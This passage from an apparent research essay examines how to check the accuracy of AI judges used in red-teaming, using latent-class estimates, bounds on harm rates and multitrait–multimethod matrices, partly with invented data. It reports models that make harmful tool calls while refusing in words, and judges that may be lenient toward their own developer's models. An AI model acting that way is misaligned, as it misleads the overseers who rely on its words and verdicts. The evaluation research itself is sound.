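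Two judges don't give enough information for one target model, but they can for two. The method, known as Hui–Walter, has three assumptions, which *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* sets out for tests on livestock. Translated to red-teaming, the judges' errors must be independent given the truth, each judge must have the same error rates for both target models, and the models' true success rates must differ. It follows that:

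- For each target model, the covariance between the two judges' flags is J₁J₂θ(1 − θ), where J is a judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and θ is the true success rate.
- For each judge, the difference between its flag rates for the two models is J times the difference in θ.

Solving these equations with X-AgentRed's rates gives very different answers for different pairs:

| Target models used | Estimated true rates | Opus 5: sensitivity, specificity | GPT-5.6 Sol: sensitivity, specificity |
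|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 53% and 12% | 95%, 94% | 63%, 86% |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% and 38% | 80%, 103% | 59%, 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% and 11% | 175%, 104% | 41%, 83% |

The first row looks reasonable on its own, but the second gives a much higher rate for GLM-5.2, and a sensitivity of 175% is impossible. Sampling error affects the last row, because the GPT-5.6 Sol judge's rates for those two models are only four points apart. A judge that is lenient towards its own developer's models would also break the assumption of constant error rates, and the last row uses both models for which that is a concern. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that a judge's error rates don't generally carry over from one agent to another.

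Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without an assumption about how the judges' errors are related, any set of verdicts is compatible with any true rate of harmful responses from 0% to 100%. This is because the judges might treat harmful and harmless responses in exactly the same way, in which case the verdicts would look the same however many responses were harmful.

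Even rough outside information narrows the range. If people have established that a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, and it flags a share p of responses, then:

(p + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ p / a

The limits hold no matter how the judges' errors are related. Suppose earlier checks had found that both X-AgentRed judges had a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 90%. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the target model, Opus 5's flags would then imply a true rate between 40% and 57.5%, while the other judge's flags would imply one between 15% and 29.5%. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one judge must be less accurate on these scenarios than the earlier checks implied. A researcher could discover this without labelling any of the scenarios. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* develops the same kind of check by listing every combination of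 error rates that is logically consistent with the verdicts, including those with shared errors.

### The multitrait–multimethod matrix

Psychologists face a similar problem when two questionnaires give similar scores for a personality trait, perhaps only because people answer both in the same style. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and comparing all the correlations in one table, the multitrait–multimethod matrix. For red-teaming, the traits can be refusal and harm, and the methods a prompted language model and a trained classifier.

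The matrix below uses invented data for 100 tasks. For each task, both methods measure the refusal rate over all responses and the average harm score over the responses that neither method classifies as refusals.

| | Refusal, language model | Harm, language model | Refusal, classifier | Harm, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, language model | (0.92) | | | |
| Harm, language model | −0.45 | (0.88) | | |
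| Refusal, classifier | 0.80 | −0.30 | (0.95) | |
| Harm, classifier | −0.28 | 0.65 | −0.40 | (0.90) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, or how well a measure correlates with itself when repeated. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) restates Campbell and Fiske's criteria for reading such a table. Applied to this one, and ignoring minus signs, the main ones are:

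- The reliabilities should be the highest values.
- Different methods should agree about the same trait. Here the correlations are 0.80 for refusal and 0.65 for harm.
- Those correlations should exceed the ones between different traits measured by different methods, here 0.30 and 0.28.
- They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, here 0.45 and 0.40.

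The last comparison is the hardest test for a judge. If the correlation between the two harm scores were only 0.35, while the correlation between the language model's refusal and harm scores were −0.75, the model's harm score would depend more on how it scored refusal than on anything the classifier detects as harm.

In the matrix, refusal and harm correlate at about −0.43 when one method measures both and at about −0.29 when different methods do. Using the same judge therefore adds roughly 0.14 to the strength of the correlation. This is a method effect, meaning a correlation that comes from how the traits are measured. Some of the remaining −0.29 could also be a method effect if the language model and the classifier share errors.

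Researchers have used the matrix to study language models, though not for red-teaming judges. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gave models two personality questionnaires and required correlations between matching traits to exceed those between non-matching traits by more than 0.40 on average. The invented harm measures would fail that standard, because their correlation of 0.65 exceeds the four correlations between harm and refusal by only about 0.29 on average.

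*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also built a matrix, from data in which each row was a target model. Comparisons from so few models are imprecise. With 25 independent models, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.83. In a separate test of whether self-reports predicted behaviour, the study used human ratings as the main criterion because language-model judges might share biases. For the same reason, two prompted language models barely count as separate methods of judging harm.

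### Removing the built-in dependence first

The matrix overstates how much judges agree about harm if refusals automatically receive a harm score of 0. Suppose half of the responses are refusals, and each of two judges gives the rest scores with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Even if the judges' scores for the non-refusals are uncorrelated, their harm scores have a correlation of 0.82 over all responses, because the scoring rule gives every refusal a 0 from both judges.

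Restricting the harm scores to non-refusals removes this effect. But if each data point is a single response, the refusal flag then never varies and its correlations are undefined. The invented matrix uses task averages instead, so refusal rates can vary while the harm scores still exclude refusals. Both methods should use the same set of non-refusals, or differences in how they classify refusals will also affect the harm scores.

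Another solution is to define refusal and harm so that a response can show both. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, recorded separately whether a model refused in words and whether it called a tool to fetch a web page for a harmful request. Across seven open-weight models, 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn, ranging from 0% for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. A scoring rule that sets harm to 0 whenever a refusal appears would count all of these calls as harmless.

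Counting tool calls also misses harmful answers given without the tool. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but gave harmful answers without it for another 59.5%. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers whether or not the model had used the tool. GPT-4o's κ against one person's labels for 400 outputs was 0.74, compared with 0.77 for a judge based on Claude and 0.70 for one based on Gemini. Combining these judges with a second way of measuring written refusal would provide most of what a matrix needs.

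### Evidence of method effects

When a judge scores several traits in one prompt, as ANCHOR's judge and Petri's default judge do, one score may influence another. This resembles the halo effect in psychology, in which an overall impression of a person affects ratings of their specific qualities.

In 2026, researchers trying to make Petri's audits more realistic compared its judge's scores for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a target model says it is being tested, with human annotations. They then changed the judge to score one dimension at a time, except for the overall rating of concerning behaviour, which kept the full list because it is meant to draw on the other dimensions. The change suggests that scoring dimensions together made the awareness scores less accurate, possibly because of a halo effect or because a long list of instructions is hard to follow.

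Scoring the same transcripts with one prompt that covers both refusal and harm, and again with a separate prompt for each, would show how much the combined prompt changes the correlation between the two scores. If the correlation is −0.6 with the combined prompt and −0.4 with separate prompts, the combined prompt made the negative correlation stronger by 0.2. This comparison requires no human labels, but some would be needed to show which scores are more accurate.

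Separate prompts don't help if the judge's verdict depends on the wrong feature of the response. Gao found that refusal wording could change prompted judges' verdicts even when the harmful content remained. In a matrix, this would strengthen the correlation between the prompted judge's refusal and harm scores and weaken its agreement with a better measure of harm.

Changing one feature of a text provides more direct evidence than correlations do. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to texts in four domains. Some edits changed only the style and others changed the substance, and human annotators determined which way the verdict should move. Seven judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts the same when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the substance changed. They usually noticed when a claim became broader, but largely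 missed when it was asserted more strongly.

A red-teaming version could start with a harmful answer and remove the information that makes it useful while keeping its length and tone. A judge of harm should give the edited answer a lower score. Two judges that fail to do so could still agree with each other on almost every response.
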